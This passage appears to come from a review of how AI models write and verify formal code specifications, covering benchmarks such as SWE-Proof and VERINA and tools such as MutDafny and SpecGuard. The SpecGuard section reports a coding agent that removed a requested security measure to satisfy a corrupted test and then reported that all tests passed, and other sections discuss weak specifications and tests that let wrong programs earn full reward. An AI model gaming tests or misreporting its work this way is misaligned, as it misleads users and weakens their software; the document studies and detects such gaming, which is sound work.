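Faults like this lower a model's score, because nobody can prove a false theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two models on both versions. Neither model proved any of the originals, but one proved three of the corrected versions and the other proved two. Statements that are too weak raise the score instead. Aristotle, an AI system for proving theorems, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal version was weaker than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

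### Why the success rates differ so much

Endres, Lee, Thakur, Sosso and their colleagues all used HumanEval problems, and almost the same ones, since CLEVER includes 161 of the 164. Their best results nevertheless differ widely:

| Study | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Endres and colleagues | At least one of ten postconditions is correct on the tests | 96% |
| Endres and colleagues | At least one of ten is correct and catches every faulty program | 62% |
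| Lee and Heo | Accepts correct outputs and rejects most shuffled ones | 63% |
| Thakur and colleagues | Proof of equivalence to the reference | 1.9% |
| Sosso and colleagues | Proof of equivalence to the reference | 41.6% |
| Sosso and colleagues | An agent judges the specification valid | 98.8% |

The studies also used different models, languages and numbers of attempts, so scoring does not explain all of the variation. But the last two rows describe the same agent on the same problems and differ only in what counted as success.

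The first specification for the largest element, which requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, would also score differently in each study. It is correct by Endres and colleagues' first measure because every correct program satisfies it. By their second measure, it catches programs whose result is too small but misses those whose result is too large. Ye and colleagues' tests would show that it is too weak if they included a wrong output that it accepts, such as 6 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5].

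Lee and Heo's test would be about equally likely to pass or fail this specification. Their wrong outputs come from other inputs, and another array's largest element is about as likely to be too small, which the specification rejects, as too large, which it accepts. The specification would therefore reject about half of the wrong pairs, and the threshold is half. Lee and Heo report that raising the threshold changes Expecto's results only slightly, so few of Expecto's specifications can be this close to it.

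CLEVER's method would reject the weak specification if the reference also required the result to occur in the array, because the two would not be equivalent. But if the reference omitted that requirement too, the weak specification would pass and the repaired one would fail.

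## Which is harder now, finding the proof or writing the specification?

Models write better specifications than they did in 2023, but they have improved much faster at finding proofs. For *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. For each specification that passed their quality checks, they asked nine models to write a program and a proof that it meets the specification, a task they call vericoding. A model usually had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages between them.

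| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The Lean figures leave out FVAPPS, whose weaker specifications allow more trivial solutions. Other sources had weak specifications too. When Bursuc and colleagues read five successful answers for each language and source, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. They still count these as valid tasks, "just different tasks than originally intended". Including them is reasonable for measuring proof finding, but not for measuring whether the programs do what programmers intended. A later thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), reused three of the benchmark's Lean sets and left out six others because of their specifications.

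### Proofs for a given specification

In the vericoding experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a verified program for 15.3% of VERINA's 189 Lean tasks. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 68.8% with ordinary Lean tools, and for 74.6% when it planned the program and the proof together, according to *P³* (2026).

An easier version of the task also supplies the program, leaving only the proof to be written. In 2025, Ye and colleagues' best model proved 4.9% of these programs correct. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, settled all 189 tasks with EasyProver, a system that splits a proof among copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. "Settled" includes refutations, which are proofs that a program does not meet its specification. An earlier system from Harmonic had proved 160 of the tasks and refuted 23. For each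 refuted task, either the benchmark's program or its specification must be wrong.

| Benchmark | Earlier best result | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 programs | 4.9% proved (2025) | 100% proved or refuted |
| NTP4VC, 600 proof obligations from industrial software | 3.0% proved (early 2026) | 99.5% proved or refuted |
| VeriSoftBench, subset of 100 theorems | 69% proved (February 2026) | 93% to 100% proved |

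Most of this progress is recent. In March, *WybeCoder* (2026) still found that models soon passed the tests on nearly every VERINA and CLEVER problem, while their proofs lagged far behind. In May, GPT-5.5 could write correct programs for 92.18% of VeriContest's Rust problems but could supply a missing proof for only 13.95%. By October, a Rust verifier that uses Lean for its proofs had solved the benchmark, according to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026).

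Theorems inside large projects are harder to prove because they depend on definitions in many files. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects on subjects such as compilers and type systems. The best model tested, Gemini-3-Pro, proved 34.8% with the whole project to search and 41.0% when it received only the relevant definitions and lemmas. The 100-theorem subset in the table is easier because the model also sees the lemmas that come before each theorem in its file. Without those lemmas, Gemini-3-Pro's score on the subset fell from 65% to 41%.

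Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, found that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex proved 93 to 100 of the 100 theorems without special tools. Excluding proofs that use non-standard axioms, some of which come from the projects themselves, lowers the range to 82 to 89. Lwin did not run the full set of 500.

Finding proofs is still an unsolved problem. Ganguly and colleagues also had a model write Rust solutions to programming puzzles, translated the code into Lean, and had a model state properties for EasyProver to prove. A proof must also show that every index is within its array's bounds and that no sum overflows, since Rust's integers have a fixed size. With 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 (52.7%). It proved 66.7% of the statements for easy puzzles and 37.6% for hard ones. Some of the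 unproved statements may be false, because a model wrote them and testing had removed only those with an easily found counterexample.

### SWE-Proof

All these benchmarks supply the specification, but a user who reports a bug usually doesn't. Ma, Mikek and colleagues built SWE-Proof to find out how much difference this makes. It covers the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the developers' own fix and with tests hidden from the model. The median fix adds four lines and removes two.

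For every issue, the researchers' software produced a specification, an implementation and a proof in each of three systems: Nagini, Velvet and Lean. The matplotlib issue about cut-off histograms shows the parts. In Lean, the specification takes a list of points, `verts`, and describes the box that should enclose them:

```
match result with
| none => verts = []
| some (xmin, xmax, ymin, ymax) =>
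    verts ≠ [] ∧
    (∀ v ∈ verts, xmin ≤ v.1 ∧ v.1 ≤ xmax ∧
                  ymin ≤ v.2 ∧ v.2 ≤ ymax) ∧
    (∃ a ∈ verts, a.1 = xmin) ∧ (∃ b ∈ verts, b.1 = xmax) ∧
    (∃ c ∈ verts, c.2 = ymin) ∧ (∃ d ∈ verts, d.2 = ymax)
```

Here `v.1` and `v.2` are a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates. The line with ∀ ("for all") requires every point to be inside the box, and the lines with ∃ ("there is") require a point on each of its sides. This is the repaired largest-element specification applied four times. Without the ∃ lines, a program could satisfy the specification by returning an enormous box around any set of points.

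The other parts are:

- the axiom described earlier, that an existing matplotlib function returns every point in its "keep all" mode
- a reference implementation, a Lean loop that starts with a box around the first point and widens it as needed
- a proof that this loop meets the specification, given the axiom
- a pre-fix implementation, which reproduces the reported bug
- an equivalent patch, which makes the same change in matplotlib's own Python code

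The proof covers only the Lean loop. To conclude that the patch resolves the issue, one also has to accept that the axiom is true and that the loop and the patch do the same thing.

### The gates

Ma, Mikek and colleagues put each issue's specification and proof through a series of gates before accepting them. Some gates are mechanical checks. In the others, language models look for faults, and software then tests most of what they find. For each gate, the last column gives a fault it could catch in the matplotlib example.

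| Gate | What must hold | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The reference implementation meets the specification | The loop skips a point |
| Discrimination | The pre-fix implementation fails | The specification also accepts the box from the old code |
| Mutation | Most versions with one small change fail | The loop still passes after a `<` becomes a `>` |
| Hygiene | The proof uses no forbidden shortcuts | An unfinished step marked "sorry" |
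| Resolution | The developers' fix passes the hidden tests | A broken test setup |
| Axiom soundness | The existing functions behave as the axioms state | "Keep all" mode drops a point |
| Conformance | The implementation and the patched project agree on at least 100,000 inputs | They return different boxes for the same points |
| Soundness and completeness | Models find no correct program that fails and no wrong one that passes | A box that is too large passes |
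| Property-based tests | The verifier gives the expected verdict on a stored set of right and wrong programs | A correct loop in a different style fails |
| Equivalence | Every step of the implementation corresponds to the patch | The loop handles an empty list but the patch does not |
| Leakage | The specification reveals no more about the fix than the issue does | It names the line to change |

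The models that looked for faults did not see the developers' fix. Whenever they found a fault, the specification went back for revision, and all 500 issues eventually passed in all three systems. Across the three systems, the conformance gate found no disagreements on 129.8 million inputs, and the verifiers gave the expected verdict on all 16,118 stored programs. These are strong checks of whether a specification agrees with the developers' fix, but weaker evidence that the fix is what the user wanted.

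### What a correct specification is worth

Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to resolve all 500 issues under several conditions. It could read and run the project's code but not see the hidden tests. The table shows how often its patches passed the hidden tests, giving a range where the three systems produced different results.

| What the model had besides the issue and the code | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
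| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| The functions and files, a verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 89.8% to 92.4% |
| A correct specification and a verifier | 94.0% to 96.2% |

With a correct specification, the model resolved 95.1% of issues on average, about 10 points more than it did unaided. The specification reveals which functions to change, and that information alone accounted for 3.2 points of the gain. The remaining 6.9 points include any benefit of also having a verifier.

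Ma, Mikek and colleagues conclude that a model gains nothing from writing its own specification, but this applies when the model has only the issue to work from. Once it had the names of the functions and files to change, writing and verifying a specification was associated with a further gain of about 3 points, from 88.2% to an average of 91.5%. The difference is small and comes from one run with each system, but it suggests that finding everything a specification should cover is a large part of the difficulty.

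Proving was rarely the obstacle. Under a stricter rule, the model also had to submit an implementation with a proof, and at least two of three model judges had to agree that the implementation did the same thing as the patch. It then scored 84.0% to 85.4% with its own specifications and 93.6% to 95.0% with correct ones. In each system, these scores were within 1.6 points of those on tests alone.

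Opus 4.8 could have made its own specifications easy to prove, so its success with the supplied ones is more informative. In the runs with Nagini, its submissions kept at least 99.9% of the supplied clauses, so it did not complete its proofs by weakening the specifications. For issues of this size, proving a program correct was much easier for Opus 4.8 than stating fully what the program should do.

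### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The hidden tests overstate how many issues the model fixed. An auditing model checked each of the unaided model's passing patches, looking for another test that the developers' fix would pass and the patch would fail. Software ran each proposed test to confirm the result. After this audit, the pass rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%.

The drop of 26.8 percentage points is a share of all 500 issues, which makes it 134 patches. The audit therefore found a fault in 134 of the 425 patches that had passed, or about 31.5%. Ma, Mikek and colleagues confuse these two figures when they write that 26.8% of the passing patches failed the audit. They also write in an appendix that they had not yet run this audit, although their tables include its result. But a similar audit of patches written under another condition rejected about three in ten, so the rate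 is plausible.

The researchers also wrote specifications in structured English, with requirements such as "when X happens, the system shall do Y". With these, Opus 4.8 resolved 97.8% of issues, more than with any formal specification. An audit cut that figure to 80.0%, whereas 93.6% to 95.0% remained under the stricter rule applied to formal specifications. Ma, Mikek and colleagues conclude that only a formal specification closes the gap the tests leave.

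The comparison does not quite establish this, because the two groups of patches faced different checks. An auditor searched the patches written from English specifications for counterexamples. With a formal specification, the model had to prove an implementation correct, and judges then compared that implementation with the patch. Across the runs with Opus 4.8, the judges accepted 99.5% of the submissions they saw. Nobody ran the same counterexample search on the patches written from formal specifications, and it might have found faults in some of them too.

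### What models leave out

In a separate experiment, Opus 4.8 received only the issue and the project's code, and had to write a specification and an implementation that could be proved to meet it, rather than a patch. Three auditing models judged each specification by the five criteria described earlier, and a majority had to accept it on all five. The table shows the results, with the failures described in plain terms. A specification can fail in more than one way.

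| | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Part of the task missing | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Postcondition too strong | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Postcondition too weak | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Precondition excludes needed inputs | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| False axiom | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

On average, about 56% of the specifications passed. The main failure was incomplete coverage of the task, at 42.5%. The model usually described its chosen functions correctly but did not choose enough of them. Over four runs with Nagini, incomplete coverage was the only fault in more than half of the rejected specifications.

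As in the earlier file list example, a program that did only the specified part of the task would still earn the full code reward.

Faulty specifications also tended to accompany failed patches. The auditors examined the specifications the model had written for itself while fixing issues, but did not see its patches or their test results. They rejected 92.3% of those for unresolved issues and 50.5% of those for resolved ones.

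This does not show that the bad specifications caused the bad patches. In about three quarters of the runs with Nagini, the model edited the project before it had a verified implementation, so the specification often came too late to guide the fix. Misreading the issue could have led the model to get both the specification and the patch wrong. Even when the auditors rejected a specification, the model resolved the issue 78% of the time, compared with 98% when they accepted it.

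Ma, Mikek and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the issues cannot explain the whole association, since the auditors also rejected about half of the specifications for resolved issues. This shows that the auditors were measuring something other than whether the patch worked, but harder issues could still produce both more faulty specifications and more failed patches.

### Judges and authors with different information

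The 56% figure depends on verdicts from language models, which could run programs through the verifier and test axioms against the project's real functions as well as read the text. In the runs with Nagini, all three auditors reached the same overall verdict on 82% of the specifications, but models with the same blind spot can all give the same wrong verdict. Ma, Mikek and colleagues call the verdicts evidence rather than proof. They checked some of the benchmark's own specifications by hand and found them correct, but could not check them all.

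The models that wrote the "correct" specifications also had a large advantage. They could see the developers' fix and the hidden tests, and they could revise a specification after each failed gate. Opus 4.8 had to work from the issue and the existing code. Its lower success rate therefore reflects missing information about what the developers wanted as well as any difficulty in writing formulas.

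In one issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the missing information contradicts the request. The user complained about the first in a list of thresholds and proposed limiting thresholds to at most 1. The developers made the first threshold infinite instead, and the hidden test requires this. A specification based on the issue alone would be wrong by that test, so the supplied specification had to include infinity, which does not appear in the issue. Ma, Mikek and colleagues allowed such exceptions to the leakage rule for 11 of the 500 issues in Lean, 17 in Nagini and 37 in Velvet. These exceptions are too few to account for the whole gain in the Lean runs, but they show how a "correct" specification can contain part of the answer.

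The English specifications raised the score on hidden tests as much as the formal ones did, which supports the same conclusion. This suggests that, for passing those tests, a precise description of the desired behaviour matters more than the language it is written in.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues also tested only one model, while the strongest results on proof finding come from other models, such as Claude Fable 5. Some of the apparent difference between proving and specifying could therefore be a difference between models. Sosso and colleagues, however, measured both skills with the same agents on CLEVER's short problems. The agents wrote specifications that they judged valid for up to 98.8% of tasks, and proved programs correct for up to 92.3% of the tasks whose reference specification was sound. Writing the specification was no harder than proving on these problems, although the agents were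 judging their own models' work. The difficulty that SWE-Proof measures seems to come from real projects, where a request may involve several functions and leave much unsaid.

### Larger changes

A correct specification still helped on larger tasks when it was written in structured English, but not when it was formal. Ma, Mikek and colleagues repeated the experiment on 242 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the developers' changes add or modify about nine functions on average, compared with two in the main set.

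| What Opus 4.8 had besides the issue and the code | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.2% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 49.2% to 50.8% |
| The functions and files to change | 61.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 55.8% to 59.9% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 73.1% |

The model's score now fell by more than 10 points when it wrote its own specification, and even a correct formal specification did not improve the score. The tests were also less reliable. The counterexample audit lowered the unaided result from 61.2% to 17.4%.

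The researchers kept these 242 tasks because they could build a specification for each that passed every gate in all three systems and in English. They had to leave out 24 others, including the 22 described earlier, whose changes no specification of returned values could capture.

The formal specifications for SWE-bench Pro describe little more than one function per task on average, about the same as in the main set, where the fixes are much smaller. Ma, Mikek and colleagues suggest that the formal specifications drew the model's attention to one part of the change and away from the rest. The English specifications tend to be broader, because adding a requirement in English takes only a sentence, whereas adding it formally requires first modeling the relevant code. In one Django issue, only the English version required that clearing an object's identifier not trigger another database query.

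## Can software detect a wrong specification?

When Ma, Mikek and colleagues built SWE-Proof, they could test every specification against the developers' fix and the hidden tests. Someone writing a specification for a new program has neither. Software can still find many faults if it can compare the specification with a program, some examples or a second description of the task.

### Contradictions and empty conditions

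The easiest checks need only the specification. Software can test whether a precondition contradicts itself by writing a method with that precondition and "assert false" as its body. If Dafny proves the assertion, no input satisfies the precondition. This check would expose the search whose array had to be both ascending and descending. Postconditions take more work to check because every permitted input needs an acceptable output. The impossible DafnyBench task has an acceptable output for some pairs of numbers but none for 4 and 8.

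*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also checks which variables the postconditions mention. It raises its most serious flag if no postcondition depends on the input or none constrains the output. As a specification for sorting, "The output is in order" gets that flag because it doesn't mention the input. A milder flag marks outputs that the postconditions only partly constrain. In six open-source verified systems, the flags led to the discovery of five bugs. Two were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, where the specifications for encrypting and decrypting allowed a program to return a single zero byte whatever the input. But the first largest-element postcondition passes this check, since it mentions both the array and the result.

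A condition can also be vacuous, meaning that it is true for an empty reason. Suppose the author of the search specification types −2 instead of −1 in the clause for a missing number:

```
  ensures p == -2 ==> k !in a[..]
```

A correct search never returns −2, so it meets this clause whatever follows the arrow. Because of this error, a program that always returns −1 meets the whole specification. Software can detect the error by replacing the part after the arrow with "false" and verifying the correct search again. If the proof still succeeds, that part of the clause has no effect. If the clause correctly used −1 instead of −2, the altered version would forbid the search from returning −1, and the proof would fail.

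Goldweber and colleagues cite a verified smart contract (a program that manages money on a blockchain) whose specification was partly vacuous. In January 2022 Notional Finance found that the deployed contract allowed double spending, which manual inspection had missed.

Vacuity checks miss some one-way implications. For example, the specification "if the result is true, the array is sorted and rotated" is not vacuous, because a correct program sometimes returns true, but a program that always returns false also meets it.

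### Breaking the program on purpose

Mutation testing puts a small fault into a verified program and runs the verifier again. If the faulty program still verifies, the specification may be too weak. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) automate this for Dafny with 40 kinds of change, such as swapping two variables or deleting a statement. They adapted 30 of these from tools for other languages and derived the other 10 from bug fixes in public Dafny projects.

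Suppose a program finds the largest element of a list by starting with i at 0 and m at the first element, with the invariant that m is at least as large as the first i elements. If the program is changed to start m at 0, it wrongly returns 0 for [−2, −7] but still verifies under the unrepaired specification, which shows that the specification is too weak to rule out a wrong result.

However, the loop invariant can hide that weakness. Suppose the search starts at i = 1 and its invariant also states that m equals one of the first i elements. Dafny then rejects the altered program because it breaks the invariant, so the postcondition looks stronger than it is.

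MutDafny made 118,458 altered versions of 794 programs. On average, a program's specifications caught 82% of its altered versions, counting only those that were valid and on which Dafny reached a verdict. Across all programs combined, the figure is about 72%, because specifications tended to catch a smaller share in programs with many altered versions. In total, the specifications missed 30,459 versions.

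In a study by Amaral and colleagues, one person spent eight hours examining 284 survivors, all in methods with postconditions, from 24 randomly chosen files. Of these, 77 pointed to weak specifications, 50 were unclear, and 157, more than half, were false alarms because they behaved exactly like the original program. Someone had to read each survivor to identify the false alarms. The 77 came from only five specifications, one of which required that inserting a value into a search tree produce a valid tree, but not that the tree contain the value.

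### Tightening the specification on purpose

Goldweber and colleagues leave the program alone and change the specification, for example by turning "at most" into "less than". Their tool tests each change in three steps:

1. It asks Dafny whether the original specification implies the changed one. If so, it discards the change, because any program that meets the original meets the changed version too.
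2. It discards changes that make the specification vacuous.
3. It verifies the program against each changed specification that remains.

A program that passes the last step meets a requirement missing from the specification. The specification's author may have forgotten the requirement or left it out to allow programs that don't meet it.

Across all the specifications they tested, 61 changes survived, and Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of them to be false alarms. All 13 were among the 25 survivors from three verified systems, so the false-alarm rate was much higher for real software than for the small examples with known faults, which produced the other 36 survivors. Examining the survivors revealed bugs in two of the three systems. One of these systems was daisy-nfsd, a file server whose specification allowed two operations to return an error every time.

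Small changes to a specification can make an existing clause more precise but rarely add a missing one. For example, none of the tool's single changes would turn "at least as large as every element" into "occurs in the array".

Both kinds of mutation use the program as evidence of what its author meant, so they can miss a mistake that the program and specification share. One fault in a specification can also mask another. Goldweber and colleagues found three faults in the specification of QBFT, a protocol for agreeing on the next block in a blockchain. Its model of an attacker allowed too little in one respect and too much in others, and the proof passed because the faults largely cancelled out. Hand-written proofs about particular cases exposed them.

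### Scoring a specification with right and wrong answers

Examples can supply evidence of intent that is not in the program. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri scores a postcondition using only a few inputs and their right outputs. The postcondition is correct on these examples if it accepts every right output. To measure its strength, the software changes each output in up to five ways, and the score is

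number of wrong outputs rejected / number of wrong outputs tried.

For integers, it adds or subtracts a random number between 1 and 10. The table shows one example, the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], whose largest element is 5.

| Output | "True" | At least every element | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (right) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 4 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
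| 6 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 9 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 14 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Score | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

The score depends on the choice of wrong outputs. With only 2 and 4, the unrepaired specification would also score 1.

Dafny checks a specification by trying to prove that the postcondition holds for the given input and output. The method therefore also works for conditions that cannot be run as code, but the solver sometimes fails. To confirm that 97 is prime, for instance, it has to consider every possible divisor up to 96. A failed proof for a wrong output counts as a rejection, so solver failures could inflate the score. To reduce this risk, Lahiri scores a specification only if Dafny has already proved that it accepts all the right outputs.

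The tool could check 64 of 153 specifications for short programming problems. With a few exceptions, those that human reviewers had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below. The specification described earlier for finding the common elements of two arrays scored 0.6 despite its "strong" label, because it accepts incomplete results. Another "strong" specification, for the greatest difference between two elements, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference. Two of the three overrated specifications Lahiri describes are also among the five weak ones that Amaral and colleagues found by mutation.

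Examples can be wrong too. Three specifications failed the correctness check because someone had miscopied the expected results, such as 25 for the cube of 5. The software detected a disagreement, but a person had to work out whether the specification or the example was wrong.

Property-based testing automatically generates many example inputs and checks a stated property on each. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* reports that this approach flagged about 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak.

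### Turning the score into a reward

SpecRL uses a similar score to train models that write specifications for existing programs. Before training, a language model proposes inputs, and SpecRL runs the program on them to obtain the outputs. The language model also suggests wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept. During training, Huang and colleagues give an answer 0.05 if it contains readable code, another 0.15 if it compiles, a further 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 more for the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

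In one example, the program returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3 for the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty array.

| Specification | Wrong pairs rejected | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Non-empty array, result at least every element | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| The same, and the result occurs in the array | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| The same for non-empty arrays, and −1 for an empty one | 4 of 4 | 1 |

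The repaired largest-element specification, in the middle row, loses an eighth of the reward because its precondition excludes empty arrays. A programmer who never meant to allow empty arrays would consider the specification complete, but under the reward, whatever the program does with them counts as intended behavior.

Specifications such as "ensures true" and "requires false" score 0 in total. Without this penalty, they would score 0.5 for verifying, while a serious specification without a successful proof would score 0.2.

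The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model on 232 longer programs it had not trained on, with eight attempts at each.

| Training | Verified | Wrong pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| Reward for matching or exceeding a reference specification | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% |

SpecRL improved both measures by five to six percentage points over supervised training, which Huang and colleagues report as relative gains of 50% and 26%. Its specifications still accepted most of the wrong pairs.

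One task illustrates the advantage of a graded score. Its function reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference specification required only that the list contain a matching item whenever the result was true, and it rejected 2 of 8 wrong pairs. Training against the reference produced a specification that also required a result of true if the first item matched. This specification rejected only 5 of the 8 pairs but already received the full score, because it was stronger than the reference. The model trained with SpecRL wrote a specification that required a result of true if an item at any position matched, and it rejected all 8.

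The graded score also has to be used with the verifier, because a specification can reject wrong outputs by rejecting right ones as well. When Huang and colleagues trained a smaller model without the reward for verification, its specifications rejected 29.4% of wrong pairs on a single attempt, up from 22.2%, but fewer of them verified than after supervised training alone.

### When code and specification agree

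*VeriEquivBench* tests whether a program and its specification are equivalent. Dafny must prove first that the program meets the specification, and then that any output the specification accepts equals the program's output.

For the second proof, the software takes an arbitrary value that satisfies the specification, calls the program, and has Dafny check whether the value must equal the program's output. Dafny reasons about a called method using only its specification, so this checks whether the specification allows just one output. The repaired largest-element specification passes, and the unrepaired one fails.

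This test is strict because it fails a specification that allows several outputs, even when the programmer would accept any of them. For example, a programmer searching an array for a number may accept any position where it occurs. Among older benchmarks, 76% of the entries in DafnySynthesis passed, 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench. Not every failure indicates a mistake. One specification, for swapping the first and last elements of an array, was supposedly mistaken because it did not state that the array keeps its length. Dafny arrays cannot change length, so adding that line would not exclude any program.

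A pass does not establish that either side is right. Suppose a model misreads "return the largest element" as "return the last element" and writes:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures m == a[a.Length - 1]
{
  m := a[a.Length - 1];
}
```

Both proofs succeed because the program meets the specification and the specification allows only one output. Mutation testing would also find nothing, since any change to the result breaks the proof. The program and the specification come from the same misreading of the request, and neither proof refers to the request.

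Claude 4 Sonnet produced an equivalent program and specification for 10.34% of newly generated problems, but more than half of those programs were wrong. VeriEquivBench therefore adds a second step, in which one model translates the specification back into English and another compares the translation with the request. This step checks the specification against the programmer's intent, but it relies on a model's judgement rather than a proof.

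### Proving that a request and its tests conflict

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses proof to compare two independent accounts of a task, the request and the tests, and to find tasks in which no program can satisfy both. Such conflicts can lead a coding agent to cheat. In one case, the request included an instruction to preserve a security measure, but a corrupted test required its removal. The agent removed it and reported that all tests passed.

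SpecGuard runs before the coding agent starts:

1. One agent reads the request and the project's code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended output for any input.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without judging or correcting them.
3. A third agent writes a connector, which feeds each test's input to the Lean function and compares the output with what the test demands.
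4. Lean tries to prove that at least one test fails.

If f ranges over programs, the resulting certificate establishes

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f),

which means that no program satisfies both formal versions. Lean needs no proof search, because it only has to run the function on particular inputs. In one Django task, the request says that years should have four digits, with leading zeros if necessary. The specification turns year 1 into "0001", the corrupted test demands "001", and Lean confirms that they differ.

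If the connector cannot represent every test, SpecGuard usually returns "inconclusive". It can also run the specification and report a conflict based on the result, without a certificate. Biyani and Dvijotham tested it on 349 SWE-bench tasks, each with one test altered to contradict the request. False alarms are conflicts reported on the unaltered tasks.

| Model | Detected | Of all tasks, certified | Declared free of conflict | Inconclusive | False alarms |
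|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |

No model has both the best detection rate and the best certification rate. False alarms also matter more if real conflicts are rare. If 50 of 1,000 tasks had a conflict, GPT-5.6 Sol would flag about 29 of them and wrongly flag 57 sound tasks.

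Biyani and Dvijotham compare SpecGuard with a judge that takes a majority vote of five GPT-5.6 Sol verdicts. The judge declared 39.8% of the altered tasks free of conflict, nearly five times SpecGuard's rate with the same model, but it also detected slightly more conflicts (60.2%) and raised fewer false alarms (2.3%). SpecGuard's miss rate is lower because it answered "inconclusive" on tasks where the judge gave a verdict. A user who stopped every task that SpecGuard marked as conflicting or inconclusive would catch about 92% of conflicts but would also hold up roughly 24% of sound tasks.

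The certificates are evidence that others can check, provided that the Lean versions are faithful to the originals. One Lean expert audited 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful. One certificate was vacuous because its proof did not depend on the conflict, although the conflict was real. A corrupted test in matplotlib required an error message, which the specification could not represent, so the connector returned "fails" regardless of what the test required.

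Most wrong verdicts also came from the connector, which caused 69% of the 99 that the researchers audited. The specification caused 20%, the translation of the tests caused 8%, and Lean's proof checking caused none. When the second agent could see both the original and the corrupted tests, and so knew which part was in dispute, GPT-5.6 Sol certified 67.0% of conflicts instead of 51.1%.

In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the request did not specify. GPT-5.6 Sol still certified a conflict in 32% of its runs on these tasks, so its specifications must have included behaviour from another source, such as the existing code. A specification written as a function also gives only one output for each input, even where the request allows several. If it returns common elements as [4, 5] and a test expects [5, 4], Lean can prove a conflict that the user would not consider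 one.

Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects. SpecGuard reported nine of them, eight with certificates. It found no conflict in one and was inconclusive on twelve.

For code rewards, the main limitation is that SpecGuard looks for contradictions, and a test suite that is merely too weak does not contradict the request. For example, "the result is at least as large as every element" is true of every correct answer to "return the largest element". A reward based on that condition would still give credit to a program that always returns 2,147,483,647, and SpecGuard would find no conflict.

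### Where undecidability returns

Several of these methods ask whether one specification implies another or whether two are equivalent. No algorithm can answer these questions for every pair. Let q be any program and x any input to it, and consider two postconditions for a function that takes a non-empty array:

- A: the result is the largest element.
- B: the result is the largest element, and q is still running on x after as many steps as the array has elements.

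Software can check both conditions for any one array and result. B always implies A, but A implies B for all arrays only if q never halts on x, because if q does halt, a long enough array makes B false. An algorithm that decided whether A implies B, or whether they are equivalent, would therefore solve the halting problem.

Undecidability also limits mutation testing. No algorithm can determine in every case whether an altered program behaves exactly like the original, so no filter can remove every false alarm like the 157 that Amaral and colleagues found by hand.

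When a solver cannot find a proof, it stops without an answer, and the consequences depend on the method. In the first step of Goldweber and colleagues' tool, a missing proof leaves a harmless change on the list, which may waste someone's time. In the third step, a missing proof causes the tool to discard a change that might have exposed a fault. Methods that compare particular inputs and outputs, such as Lahiri's and SpecGuard's, largely avoid this problem but can miss differences on other inputs.

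For short tasks, undecidability seldom prevents software from proving that two specifications are equivalent. Biyani and Dvijotham generated specifications for 187 VERINA tasks, and Lean automatically proved 180 of them equivalent to the human-written references.

An oracle that could compare any two specifications correctly would report that the repaired largest-element specification is stronger than the original. The repaired one is right for a programmer who wants the largest element, but a programmer who wants any upper bound should keep the original, because the repaired one would reject acceptable programs.

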